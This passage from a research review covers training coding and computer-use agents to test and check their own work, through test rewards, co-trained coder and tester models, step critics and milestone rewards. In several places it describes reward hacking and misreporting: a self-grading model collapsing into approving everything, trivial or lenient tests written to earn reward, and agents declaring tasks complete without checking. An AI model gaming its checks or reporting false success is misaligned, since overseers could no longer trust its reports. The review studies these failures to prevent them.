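The difficulty of the variants matters, however, because an agent can learn to catch easy ones without learning much about testing. When the team used only rule-made variants, the agent's tests caught every variant for all of the training issues, but only 66% of new variants on other issues. With variants written by a strong model, the tests caught every variant for 88% of the training issues and 85% of the new issues.

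The method also rewards an assertion for rejecting wrong code but does not penalize it for rejecting correct code. When the team added that penalty in a separate experiment, the share of correct alternative patches accepted rose from 78% to 84%. The agent solved about the same share of issues, 43.3%.

### One agent for the test, another for the patch

*ExecCritic* reduces shared mistakes by having separate agents write the test and the patch. The test agent sees the issue and the buggy code, but not the repair agent's work. The harness accepts its test if the test fails on the buggy code. The test then stays fixed, so the repair agent cannot weaken it to make its patch pass while revising the patch for up to five rounds. Both agents start from the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so they may still misread an issue in the same way.

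The team trained the test agent with GRPO. A test earns 0 unless it fails on the buggy code and passes on the official fix. If it does both, the trainer runs it on up to eight other patches whose correctness is known and computes

balanced accuracy = (share of right patches accepted + share of wrong patches rejected) ÷ 2

The reward is 0.2 if the test's balanced accuracy is below 0.8, 0.5 if it is at least 0.8 but below 1, and 1.0 if the test judges every patch correctly. A test that accepts or rejects every patch has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so its reward is only 0.2.

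The team found that the test agent had to imitate a stronger model's attempts before reinforcement learning. Without that step, most of its rollouts received no reward, so GRPO had little to compare. The share of its tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code rose from 22.2% to 39.6% with imitation, then to 62.2% with reinforcement learning.

The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that the repair agent solved with tests from different sources.

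| Source of the test | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Hidden tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained agent made both repair agents worse. A test that expects the wrong behaviour also fails on the buggy code, so the harness accepts it, and the repair agent may then change a correct patch to pass it. In the payoff model, this is the loss from a false alarm. A harness that makes an agent run more tests could therefore do harm if the tests are poor.

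Training the test agent turned a loss of about 4 points into a gain of 3 to 4. That is a third to a half of the gain from the hidden tests, so there is still room for better tests. The comparison varies the quality of the tests but doesn't include a single agent with the same training that writes both test and patch, so it is unclear how much using separate agents contributed. The combined system also uses more computation than the repair agent alone.

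The skill transferred unevenly to other programming languages. After training on Python, the test agent wrote valid tests for 66.7% of Rust issues and 58.3% of C++ issues, but only 26.1% of C issues and 2.4% of Java issues.

### Training a coder and a tester together

A trainer can use the mistakes a model makes while it learns to code, instead of producing wrong patches on purpose. As the coder improves, its mistakes become subtler, so the tester gets harder examples without anyone designing them.

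*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model to write both code and tests. For each programming problem, the model writes 16 solutions and 16 tests. The trainer runs every solution against all the generated tests and a set of tests known to be correct. A solution gets a higher reward for passing more of the known-correct tests, and it counts as correct if it passes them all.

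A generated test that accepts every correct solution earns a point for each wrong solution it rejects. A test that rejects any correct solution loses a point for each wrong solution it accepts. Suppose 6 of the 16 solutions are correct. A test that accepts all 6 and rejects 7 of the wrong ones scores 7. A test that every solution passes scores 0, as does a test with an impossible expected answer, which every solution fails. A test that rejects a correct solution and accepts three wrong ones scores −3.

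The reward comes from a calculation of how well the tests distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. If a share u of the tests are valid, then a right solution passes an average share u of them. A wrong solution passes a valid test with probability a and an invalid one with probability b. The average difference between their pass rates is

difference = u × (1 − a) − (1 − u) × b

If this is positive, adding tests makes it more reliable to choose the solution that passes the most of them, and if it is negative, adding tests makes that choice less reliable.

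Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding a test just for accepting every right solution encourages trivial tests. When they tried this reward, wrong solutions passed 42.2% of valid tests, compared with 36.5% under their method, CURE. CURE raised the share of valid tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points in models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the share of correct solutions by 5.3 points. The gain in valid tests means that more tests had the right expected answers, which is easier to achieve than catching errors.

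Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used two separate models and trained them in turn. Their method, UTRL, needs a known correct solution to each problem instead of known correct tests. The tester writes a set of test cases, and the trainer discards any that the correct solution fails. It then runs the rest on eight solutions written by the coder:

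reward = 0.85 × share of solutions rejected + 0.15 × valid cases ÷ max(number of cases, 12)

The coder's reward is the share of valid cases its solution passes. The trainer discards invalid cases before scoring, so the tester can't raise the first term with a wrong expected answer.

After the coder's first round of training, the tester rejected 37.5% of its solutions, down from 62.6%. Training the tester further raised the share to 44.7%. A third round added little, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the small size of the model, Qwen3-4B.

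To measure how good the tests were, the researchers had another model write 32 solutions to each contest problem and chose the one that passed the most generated tests. With tests from the trained 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen solution was correct 14.9% of the time. The figure was 9.8% with tests from the same model before training, 13.3% with tests from GPT-4.1, and 20.3% with the official tests.

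A coder rewarded using the tester's tests solved 15.3% of the problems, almost as many as a coder trained on the official tests (15.9%). These results all come from short contest programs, where a test is just an input and an expected output. A test for a bug in a large repository must also fit the project's existing code and run with the project's tools.

### Credit for each turn

Training can also reward tests for the improvement they lead to. In *ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a model alternates between writing a program and writing tests for it, and sees the test results before its next attempt. Each test-writing turn earns a reward equal to the share of its tests that a known correct solution passes, plus credit for how much the next version of the program improves. If the program goes from passing 40% of the official tests to passing 80%, the preceding test-writing turn earns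 an extra 2 points, while valid tests alone earn at most 1.

A program gets no reward for doing well on the model's own tests, because such a reward would encourage trivial programs that pass easy tests. The first draft also gets no credit for later improvements, so the model gains nothing by deliberately writing a poor draft and fixing it later.

*ExecCritic* guards against the same trick by giving its repair agent a reward of 1.5 for a patch that is right the first time and 1.0 for one that becomes right after revision. Without the extra 0.5, the share of correct first patches fell from 68.3% to 66.4%, and the share of correct final patches fell from 72.6% to 71.4%.

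In *ReVeal*, adding credit for each turn to the outcome reward made little difference to the final score. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, a model trained with this credit solved 38.0%, compared with 37.5% for the same set-up with only an outcome reward. A model trained to answer in a single turn solved 33.9%, so most of the gain came from letting the model write tests, run them and try again.

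The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training, and more steadily than with outcome reward alone. But the part of the reward that directly concerns tests is given for validity, and a test copied from the problem's own examples is valid even if it catches no errors. In the version published the following year, Jin and colleagues report that the model kept improving its programs for more than 20 turns, although they had trained it on only three.

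### What happens when a model grades itself

All of these methods depend on something outside the model, such as a known correct solution or a set of hidden tests. *Soft-SVeRL*, from Cohere, shows what can happen without such an outside check. The team trained Command R7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions such as writing exactly three bullet points. For each request, the trainer had a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The model wrote a response, then judged whether it met each requirement, and its own judgements set the reward.

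The team tested the model on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify. The model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps, while the reward it gave itself went up. The team calls this always-yes collapse, because the model comes to approve almost everything.

A model that judges its own responses may reward its mistakes, for two reasons. It has the same blind spots when it writes and when it judges, so it is most likely to be overconfident about its own typical mistakes. It also uses the same parameters for both jobs, so an update can raise the reward by making the model more lenient or by improving its responses, and leniency may be easier to learn.

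The team trained the model as a judge on examples with known answers, and on its own recent responses when its repeated judgements of them mostly agreed. They also averaged several judgements of each requirement and penalized "yes" judgements on responses that had failed overall. With all these remedies, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. Too strong a penalty reduced the gain, probably because it also discouraged the model from approving good responses.

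A separate judge worked much better. With a 20-billion-parameter model as judge, the score reached 82.4% after 200 steps and 84.2% after 500. With a frozen copy of the original model as judge, the score neither collapsed nor improved (73.8%), so the judge has to be good enough to notice what the model gets wrong, as well as separate from it.

These experiments didn't involve code, but a coding agent whose own tests set its reward would have the same incentive to write lenient tests, and could easily do so by leaving out assertions. The hidden tests in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* remove most of that incentive, because a lenient test rejects few wrong patches and so earns little reward.

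### Labels, cost and new ways to cheat

The methods for coding differ in what the trainer must already have and where the wrong code comes from.

| Method | What the trainer needs | Source of wrong code | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* | Hidden tests | Altered patches and other rollouts | Repository issues |
| *ExecCritic* | Official fix and patches labelled right or wrong | Labelled patches | Repository issues |
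| CURE | Correct tests | The model's own solutions | Contest problems |
| UTRL | A correct solution | The coder's solutions | Contest problems |
| *ReVeal* | A correct solution and correct tests | The model's own drafts | Contest problems |

A trainer that gives an outcome reward for code usually has hidden tests already, which makes these requirements easier to meet. The trained agent doesn't need the tests afterwards. But a method can't be more reliable than its labels, so if the hidden tests wrongly reject a correct variant, the agent learns to reject correct code.

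Asking a language model to judge the tests instead of running them is risky. Rajan had a model judge whether new tests would block known wrong patches. Running the tests could check 61 of its positive judgments, and 30 of those were wrong.

A harness can apply a weaker check without any labels. It runs the agent's test on the code with and without the patch, and ignores any test that passes both times. Using this check to guide its search, the model in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 46.8% for eight independent attempts, and took about half as many steps. The check only shows that the patch changed something the test measures, so a test with the wrong expected answer can satisfy it, as *ExecCritic*'s untrained test agent showed.

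Running the tests takes time. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, each of the six rollouts for an issue has eight variants and up to five patches from other rollouts, so one update can require 78 extra test runs per issue before any revisions. *ExecCritic* has eight rollouts with up to ten runs each, or up to 80 runs. At 4 seconds per run, the median grading time Du and colleagues measured, either total takes about five minutes of machine time per issue, though a trainer can run many tests at once. Using a strong model to write the variants takes additional compute.

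*RM -RF* (2026) proposes to save this time with a model that predicts, without running a test, whether the test will work and catch more faults. But an agent trained on these predictions could learn to write tests that the model overrates. The kind of distillation Luo and colleagues used avoids the extra test runs but needs a stronger model to demonstrate the checks.

Rewarding tests also gives agents new ways to earn reward without writing better tests, several of which appeared in these experiments. When *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* counted a crash as a rejection, the share of issues solved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and precision fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. When Lee and colleagues left the minimum of 12 out of the formula for valid cases, their tester learned to write only a few trivial cases, since one easy case was enough to score 100% validity. When they removed the reward for valid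 cases, about half of the cases had wrong expected answers.

The credit for assertions has a similar weakness. It applies to every token of an assertion, so a long assertion receives more total credit than a short one that catches the same errors. The team notes that dividing the credit by length would remove this advantage, but its experiments don't show whether the agent learned to exploit it.

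## Does outcome reward teach computer-use agents to look at the screen after acting?

Outcome reward may teach agents to look at the screen after acting when they train on a live computer, but the evidence is limited. None of the studies of computer-use agents described below counted screen checks before and after training with outcome reward. They measured related behaviour, such as whether an agent recovers from a failed click or copes with a pop-up window. The clearest gains came from training agents to imitate attempts that included failures or interruptions.

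Checking also takes a different form in computer use than in coding, which makes it harder to count. A coding agent has to take a separate action to check its work, such as running a test, and researchers can count those commands. A computer-use agent usually has a new screenshot already and can compare it with the intended result without issuing a command. That comparison shows only in the agent's written reasoning or in what it does next.

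### One missed click

Suppose an agent has to add a phone number to a contact. It tries to click the Phone field but clicks a few pixels too high, and the next screenshot shows the cursor in the Name field. The agent types the number anyway, and the following screenshot shows "Ana Ruiz 555 0142" as the name and an empty Phone field. The agent clicks Save, the form closes, and the agent reports that it has added the number. Two screenshots showed the mistake before the agent saved, and reopening the contact would have shown it again.

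An agent that checked its work would name the change it expected and compare it with the screen, as in "the cursor should be in Phone, but it is in Name." Writing "I have clicked the Phone field" only restates the action. *EchoPath* (2026) presents a memory system for agents that use graphical interfaces, in which a separate model makes this comparison. That model is instructed to count a step as successful only if the expected outcome is visible in the new screenshot or other evidence proves it. It is also told not to infer success from assumed keyboard focus, such as by assuming the cursor is in Phone because the agent clicked there.

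Waiting is another sign that an agent is checking the screen. *EchoPath* labels operations that are still settling as "pending", because a page that is still loading hasn't failed. When an action has failed, an agent that checks tries something different. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) describes a run in which the agent used 15 steps and made no progress, because it kept repeating a gesture from the same starting point and changed only the end point, although the starting point was the problem.

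The last sign is reopening a saved item before finishing. *Are We There Yet?* (2026), which tests whether desktop agents can serve blind users, describes an agent that had to save a Word file as a PDF and chose the right format but never clicked the final Save button. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) reports that agents using a graphical interface often completed plausible steps and declared success without checking the exported file or saved state.

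An agent that checks only whether an item exists can miss errors in it. In *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several devices, agents sometimes wrongly declared a task complete. In 41% to 58% of those attempts, depending on the agent, the file or record existed but its contents or settings were wrong. Likewise, seeing Ana Ruiz in the contact list wouldn't show where the phone number went.

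Screen checks can also mislead a careful agent. A correct click sometimes changes nothing visible, such as when choosing a colour before drawing (*Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents*, 2026). The harness may also give the agent inaccurate information about the screen. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) traces 88 of 335 failures to observations that didn't match the live interface. One desktop agent's harness always reported a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size, so the model aimed its clicks at the wrong layout.

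### Training against recorded demonstrations

Many teams train computer-use agents without a live computer. In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recordings of phone and web tasks. They first trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to imitate 81,000 recorded steps, then applied GRPO to about 40,000 steps. For each recorded screenshot, the model proposes eight actions. Nine-tenths of the reward depends on whether the action is the same type as the recorded one, has similar text and falls inside the right screen element. The rest is for correct formatting.

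Under this reward, an agent that clicks the Name field instead of the Phone field scores almost nothing, so it learns to aim better. But every screenshot it trains on shows the result of the recorded actions, not its own. It never sees the cursor in the wrong field, so it can't learn to notice or undo the mistake.

Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound that shows how much this can matter:

chance of completing the task ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − m − v)

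Here H is the maximum number of steps, m is the average chance that the agent picks the recorded action, and v is the average chance that it picks a different action that would also work. C is at least 1 and grows as the agent reaches some screens more often than the recordings do. With 20 steps, C = 1 and v = 0, an agent that matches the recording 99% of the time is guaranteed to complete at least 80% of tasks. At 95%, the bound falls to zero. The bound also assumes that the agent never reaches a screen missing from the recordings. A contact form with a phone number in the Name field is probably missing from them.

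The recordings contain one action per screen, so an agent that chooses another sensible action is scored as if it were wrong. Waiting is one of the 13 common action types in the GUI-Libra data, but an agent that waits where the recording shows a click earns at most a tenth of the reward. The same goes for reopening a saved contact. People who know an app well probably seldom do either, so matching their actions probably teaches an agent to skip these checks.

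To limit the damage, Yang and colleagues penalise non-matching actions less when few of the eight proposals match, since an unmatched action is then more likely to be a valid alternative. They also add a term that keeps the policy close to the model trained by imitation. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks in running phone apps, the success rate rose from 27.0% to 42.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 30.4% to 42.6% for the 8-billion model. On live websites, the 8-billion model improved from 19.3% to 28.0%. These gains come from imitation and reinforcement learning together, and they measure completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agents checked their work more.

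Another comparison by the team suggests that untrained models make poor use of what they see. Adding a module that summarises each step raised success on AndroidWorld by 9.5 points for the untrained 4-billion-parameter model and 8.7 points for the 8-billion one, more than half the gain from training. The summaries may help by recording what each action did, or just by reminding the model of its progress.

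### Live training with a reward at the end

In live training, the agent does encounter its own mistakes. Suppose it attempts the phone-number task in a group of eight rollouts, and a click misses in two of them. In one, the agent notices and corrects the field. In the other, it keeps typing and fails. If nothing else goes wrong, seven rollouts pass and GRPO gives each an advantage of about +0.38, while the failed one gets −2.65. The update therefore favours correcting the field over continuing to type, although the reward has no term for looking at the screen.

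The same −2.65 applies to every correct step of the failing rollout, such as opening the contacts app and finding Ana Ruiz. Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, point out that a failed attempt often doesn't show which earlier action caused the failure. They worked with 300 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate real desktop programs. The starting model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, sometimes solved 86 of them in trial runs. Of the other 214, it solved only about 2% even once in eight attempts. They trained only on the 86, because the agent learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

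Their alternative, ENVS, separates finding good attempts from learning. At each step, the model proposes several next actions, and the system groups those that do roughly the same thing. It explores the largest groups in separate virtual machines, runs each attempt to the end, and keeps only those that OSWorld's evaluator accepts. The model then imitates every step of the successful attempts, giving more weight to rarely solved tasks and less to each step of a long attempt.

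ENVS discards failed attempts, so it doesn't penalise the good steps in them. But when a successful attempt includes a missed click and its correction, the agent learns both.

Zhou and colleagues compared ENVS with ARPO, a live reinforcement learning method based on GRPO that also replays past successes. They tested every model on the ordinary tasks and on a version with interruptions, such as a notification, a dialog box or a window that takes the keyboard focus. The agent has to dismiss the interruption, click back into its window or wait, so this version comes close to testing whether the agent looks at the screen. The table shows the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts.

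| Training | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 20.3% |
| ARPO without interruptions | 26.7% | 23.7% |
| ARPO with interruptions | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| ENVS without interruptions | 30.3% | 28.3% |
| ENVS with interruptions | 29.0% | 29.0% |

Live reinforcement learning without interruptions raised the agent's score by 4.0 points on uninterrupted tasks and 3.4 points on interrupted ones. Interruptions lowered the trained agent's score by 3.0 points and the untrained agent's by 2.4, so the agent got better at the tasks but not at handling surprises. ARPO with interruptions, which should have taught the agent to handle them, scored only 1.4 points above the untrained model on interrupted tasks. On the 86 training tasks, it scored 62.8%, compared with 66.3% for the untrained model.

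These differences are small, since one percentage point is three tasks. Attempts were also limited to 15 steps, so an agent that uses three of them on a dialog box may run out before it finishes. ENVS did much better with interruptions, solving 88.4% of the training tasks. On the other 214 tasks, ENVS and ARPO trained with interruptions both solved 5.1%, so most of ENVS's gain was on tasks it had practised.

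*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) compares demonstration matching and live training more directly, in an artificial environment of linked screens with unfamiliar icons. Each screen has "home" and "back" icons, so an agent that takes a wrong turn can see where it is and return. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B learned by imitation, another had further training with a reward for each step, and a third trained live with a reward of 1 for reaching the target screen and 0 otherwise. In interactive tests with five attempts per task, the three versions reached the target at least once on 20.9%, 22.3% and 25.2% of tasks, respectively.

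Live training helped on long routes and hurt on short ones. When the target was seven clicks away, the agent succeeded within five attempts 8.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% after training with step-by-step reward. At two clicks, the figures were 66.7% and 70.1%. Longer routes offer more chances to go wrong and turn back, and the paper includes an example of backtracking. But on a single attempt the two agents were almost equal, at 17.5% and 17.2%. Live training therefore seems to have done more to vary the agent's attempts, which helps when it has five, than to teach it to recover within one attempt.

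### What researchers have measured before and after training

*Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measures most directly how an agent responds to a failed action. The researchers give the agent an unchanged phone screen and a history in which it has just acted, then record how often it repeats the failed action and how often it takes the right corrective one. The table shows the results for a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B at different stages of training.

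| Stage of training | Repeats the failed action | Takes the right corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.0% | 35.0% |
| Imitation of successful steps | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| Imitation with 30% simulated failures | 26.5% | 45.5% |
| The same, then GRPO with a reward for matching the recorded action | 25.5% | 44.9% |

Imitating only successful steps made the agent slightly worse at recovering from failed actions, as one would expect if it never saw a failure. Including failures in the training data improved recovery a great deal. Adding reinforcement learning with a reward for matching actions did not improve it further, even though some training examples showed a failed action and rewarded the right correction. Recovery rose again, to 48.1%, only when the reward also scored the agent's judgement of whether its last action had worked.

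The reward here was for single recorded steps, so the result doesn't measure the effect of outcome reward. The test also counts only a particular correction as right, which may partly explain why GPT-5.1 scored 21.9% on recovery even though it repeated the failed action in only 11.0% of cases.

The best evidence on live training with a reward based on the final result comes from *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its agents could click on the screen, run commands or call services directly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B first imitated 100 attempts by GLM-5.2, then trained with GRPO on 208 tasks in simulated personal computers. The reward was 1 for a completed task, up to 0.1 for the correct parts of an incomplete one, and −1 for a malformed action, which also ended the attempt.

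Reinforcement learning helped mainly on tasks that took many steps. On three outside benchmarks, the agent solved 34.9% of tasks within 40 steps after imitation learning and 36.8% after reinforcement learning. Allowing up to 120 steps raised the success rate by 9.7 points after imitation learning and by 17.0 points after reinforcement learning. Noticing and repairing mistakes could explain this pattern, but so could better planning or greater persistence.

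The trained agent also used the screen less. Clicks and other actions in the graphical interface made up 16.3% of the untrained model's tool calls, 4.3% after imitation and 1.6% after reinforcement learning. An agent that adds a phone number with a command doesn't risk missing a text field when it clicks, and it can check the result by reading the record back, as a coding agent does. When agents can use either commands or the graphical interface, better results may come with fewer screen checks. Most of the shift came from imitating GLM-5.2, so outcome reward at most continued it.

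Trained agents seldom try to undo their mistakes. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) took successful desktop attempts, pushed the agent off course partway through, and let it continue. They counted a recovery if replaying the rest of the original actions then completed the task, which misses agents that fix the problem another way. Agents rarely recovered unprompted, but their success rose more than tenfold with a separate recovery step. That step also supplied a screenshot of the state to return to, so the gain doesn't come only from telling the agent to recover. They didn't compare agents before and after reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training weakened this behaviour or never developed it.

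The figures on false completion also come only from agents that had already been trained, so they don't show whether training made early stopping or skipped final inspections more or less common. In *Are We There Yet?*, 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19.1%) ended in a termination failure, a category that includes stopping too early and repeating an action without noticing that nothing useful was happening. GPT-5's share was 17.6%. In one failure, the agent had already created the new Excel sheet it was asked for but kept adding more. *DevicesWorld* and *GUI vs. CLI* have the same limitation.

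### Do the coding findings carry over?

GRPO assigns credit the same way in coding and live computer use, so an agent trained live should learn to check its screen under the same conditions that favour testing in code. The agent must sometimes fail, the screenshot must show the failure, and the agent must be able to repair it. The coding agents that came to check more had generous limits and moderately difficult tasks. Wang and colleagues come closest to those conditions. They kept only tasks that trial agents solved some of the time, and their agent improved mainly on long attempts.

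Other setups are much less favourable to this habit. Demonstration matching gives no credit for noticing a mistake, because the agent never faces the consequences of one. Reopening a saved item could use a fifth of the 15 steps that Zhou and colleagues allowed, which counts heavily against a final inspection in the payoff model.

An agent can compare the latest screenshot with the change it intended without taking an extra step, and outcome reward should encourage this more than final inspection. Coding agents offer little guidance on how strong that effect is. Du and colleagues could use a program to detect that their agent had reread a file. Nearly every computer-use agent already receives a screenshot, so an equivalent count for screens would have to show that the agent used it.

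## How can training reward computer-use agents for noticing what an action did?

Most designs that compare screens use a separate model to detect what an action did. That model corrects the agent while it works or sets a more accurate reward. These designs don't reward the agent itself for noticing, though a more accurate reward can still indirectly teach it to check.

In the phone-number task, the agent might correct its missed click in one rollout and save the number in the wrong field in another. The form closes normally in both, so a grader that checks only the last screenshot passes both, and the update doesn't favour the correction. If the grader reopens the contact instead, the second rollout fails and the update favours the first.

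A grader can fail a rollout that succeeded (a false negative) or pass one that failed (a false positive). On average, the difference in reward between a success and a failure is

reward gap = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

If a grader fails 10% of successes and passes 20% of failures, succeeding raises the agent's chance of passing by 70 percentage points. But when the last screen hides a mistake, the grader can pass almost all of the failures it causes, so the agent gains almost nothing by catching it.

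### Comparing the screens before and after an action

*VisCritic* (Qian, 2026) trains a critic that judges one action at a time. The critic takes the user's instruction, the action, and screenshots from before and after the action. It outputs a probability that the action worked, a progress score between −1 and 1, and a label: success, no effect, wrong target, page error or timeout.

In Qian's example, an agent that means to click "Order" clicks the neighbouring "Share" button, and a pop-up opens. An image encoder divides each screenshot into patches and describes each patch as a list of numbers. The critic subtracts the "before" numbers from the "after" numbers and gives more weight to the patches that changed more:

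weight of a patch = e^(its change ÷ β) ÷ sum of e^(change ÷ β) over all patches

Training sets β, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate. Suppose there are four patches, β is 1, and the pop-up changes one patch by 3 and no others. The changed patch gets 87% of the weight. If the click had done nothing, each patch would get 25%. The critic combines the weighted changes with the action and the instruction, which here is to order something. A pop-up for sharing doesn't fit that instruction, so the critic should output a low probability, such as 0.2, and the label "wrong target". Because 0.2 is below Qian's threshold of 0.5, the harness would have the agent retry or go back.

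The missed Phone field would be harder for the critic to detect, because the only visible change is a cursor, and perhaps a highlight, in the wrong place. The critic receives the coordinates of the click but not the agent's intention, so it has to work out from the instruction that Name was the wrong field. Qian acknowledges that the critic can miss subtle changes, such as a counter going from 3 to 4, and that adverts and animations can mislead it.

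Qian tested whether images matter by comparing critics with the same output stage but different inputs. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall with missed or false detections, were 66.2 for a critic that read text descriptions of the expected change, 70.5 for one that compared raw pixels, and 84.6 for VisCritic.

Qian then attached the critic to four existing agents without retraining them. An agent built on Qwen2.5-VL improved from 22.8% to 29.4% on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, and from 14.2% to 17.1% on OSWorld. It also improved from 24.6% to 29.8% on AndroidWorld, but that is fewer than two extra tasks out of 34. The agent's own habits didn't change, so without the critic it would still continue after making mistakes.

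*GUI-PRA* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates actions before the agent carries them out. The agent proposes several actions, and a judge selects general principles from a library and turns them into criteria for the current screen. The judge gathers evidence by zooming in, listing the elements on the screen or pointing at one of them, then picks the action that best meets the criteria. Before accepting a click on Submit, for example, it checks that the required fields are filled. In the phone-number task, it could detect the empty Phone field and reject the click on Save, whereas VisCritic could flag the mistake earlier, as soon as the first click missed.

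The criteria are meant to prevent what Xiong and colleagues call the completion illusion, in which a judge gives a high score to an agent that has filled in a form but never saved it. On AndroidWorld, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 47.6% of tasks alone, 49.6% with an ordinary step judge and 54.7% with GUI-PRA. Nearly all the gain over the ordinary judge came from easy tasks. GUI-PRA can only choose among the actions the agent proposes, so it can't help when none of them is right. Like VisCritic, it assists an agent that has already been trained.

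### Step scores as a training reward

Step scores can also set the reward in training. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) trained a step-by-step judge on 52,000 examples and used it both as the reward in online reinforcement learning and as a checker while the agent works. It reports better performance on long tasks.

Using a critic like VisCritic in that role would require care. Qian built its training data without human labels by counting every step of a successful attempt as a success and pairs of nearly identical screenshots as actions with no effect. A missed click that the agent later corrected would count as a success. Waiting for a page to load might count as a failure because the screen hasn't changed yet, so an agent trained on these scores could learn not to wait.

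Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, did train agents on scores that come partly from before-and-after screens. One component of their grader reads the two screenshots around each action and writes down what changed. Another identifies which element the click hit. From the resulting timeline, the grader scores the whole rollout and sorts every step into one of nine classes, three of them harmful. Each class has a fixed score, and the reward is

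reward = score for the whole rollout + 2 × average step score

To illustrate the effect on the phone-number task, suppose that in the earlier group of eight rollouts, a useful step scores +1, a harmful step scores −1 and a successful rollout scores 1.

| Rollout | Useful and harmful steps | Reward with step scores | Advantage with step scores | Advantage with outcome reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
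| No mistake (six rollouts) | 5 and 0 | 3.00 | +0.46 | +0.38 |
| Missed click, corrected | 5 and 1 | 2.33 | −0.14 | +0.38 |
| Missed click, not corrected | 2 and 3 | −0.40 | −2.59 | −2.65 |

The step scores push the agent to aim better. But the rollout that recovered now scores slightly below the group's average, even though correcting still scores far better than carrying on. The update therefore makes that rollout's steps, including the correction, a little less likely.

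Giving each step its own score should fix this, but Wan and colleagues found no consistent gain when they tested it. Their version adds the step's score, again doubled, to the rollout's reward and compares all the steps in the group. In the example, the missed click would get an advantage of −1.8, typing into the wrong field −3.1 and the correcting click +0.1. The change in success on held-out tasks ranged from −10.0 to +10.3 points across two models and three groups of OSWorld tasks. Step scores may be too unreliable for this, since the grader's F1 for finding wrong steps was only 38.0 on a benchmark with human labels for every step.

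The averaged version did better. Adding step scores raised one agent's success on held-out presentation tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. But training with only a pass-or-fail verdict from the same grader gave 35.9%, and repeated runs typically differed by 2 to 3 points, so the benefit over the simpler reward may be noise.

### Rewards at milestones

Judging every step costs more than judging only the important ones. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) uses a small, cheap model to operate the computer while a text classifier monitors its recent reasoning and actions. When the classifier detects that the agent has completed a meaningful part of the task, a stronger model receives the instruction, the actions since the last milestone, and the screenshots from that milestone and the current moment. The stronger model checks whether the actions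 are advancing the task and whether the screen shows the intended result. If both are true, the current screenshot becomes the reference for the next check. Otherwise, the stronger model takes over.

In the phone-number task, the last milestone might be the open, unedited contact form. Once the agent writes that it has entered the number, the stronger model compares the current form with the unedited one and finds the number in the wrong field. It catches the error two steps after the missed click, but before the agent saves.

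A second classifier detects when the agent is stuck. With both classifiers, the small model EvoCUA-8B, backed by Kimi K2.5, solved 58.2% of OSWorld tasks at $0.051 each. Alone, EvoCUA-8B solved 43.3%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 60.1% at $0.132 each. Checking at fixed intervals instead gave 55.1% at a higher cost. Some of the gain over EvoCUA-8B alone comes from Kimi K2.5, which took 40.5% of the steps. Wei and colleagues use the comparison only while the agent works, so the small model does not learn from being overruled.

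*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses milestones in training through a method called ADMIRE. A language model reads a successful attempt and lists its key steps, such as "Search button clicked". When the agent finds a better route, the list changes to match. A program compares the description of each action with the next milestone and counts a match if the two texts are similar enough. In a failed rollout, every step earns a reward equal to the share of milestones reached, and the steps that reached one earn a bonus. In a successful rollout, only the steps that reached a milestone earn extra.

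ADMIRE didn't require a screen to confirm a milestone, which is a weakness when the goal is to reward agents for noticing what an action did. If the description of a click reflects what the agent meant to do, a click that misses the Phone field can still match "Phone field clicked". The failed rollout could then collect all its milestones. ADMIRE reduces this problem by keeping a separate reward for the final result, which AndroidWorld's own rules determine, and by giving milestones less weight as training goes on.

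Milestone rewards may also discourage final inspections. Reopening the saved contact to check it earns a bonus only if the model that wrote the milestone list included that step, and the list changes to follow more efficient routes. In a group where most rollouts succeed, a step that earns no bonus scores below average, so the update makes it less likely.

Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 32.8% of AndroidWorld tasks before training, 39.7% after training with outcome reward, 36.2% with step-by-step scores and 44.0% with ADMIRE. On the hardest tasks, it solved 14.3% before training, 9.5% with outcome reward and 19.0% with ADMIRE. Those percentages fit 3, 2 and 4 tasks out of 21, so they are weak evidence about long tasks. The results don't show whether the agent recovered from more of its mistakes.

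### Graders that inspect the computer

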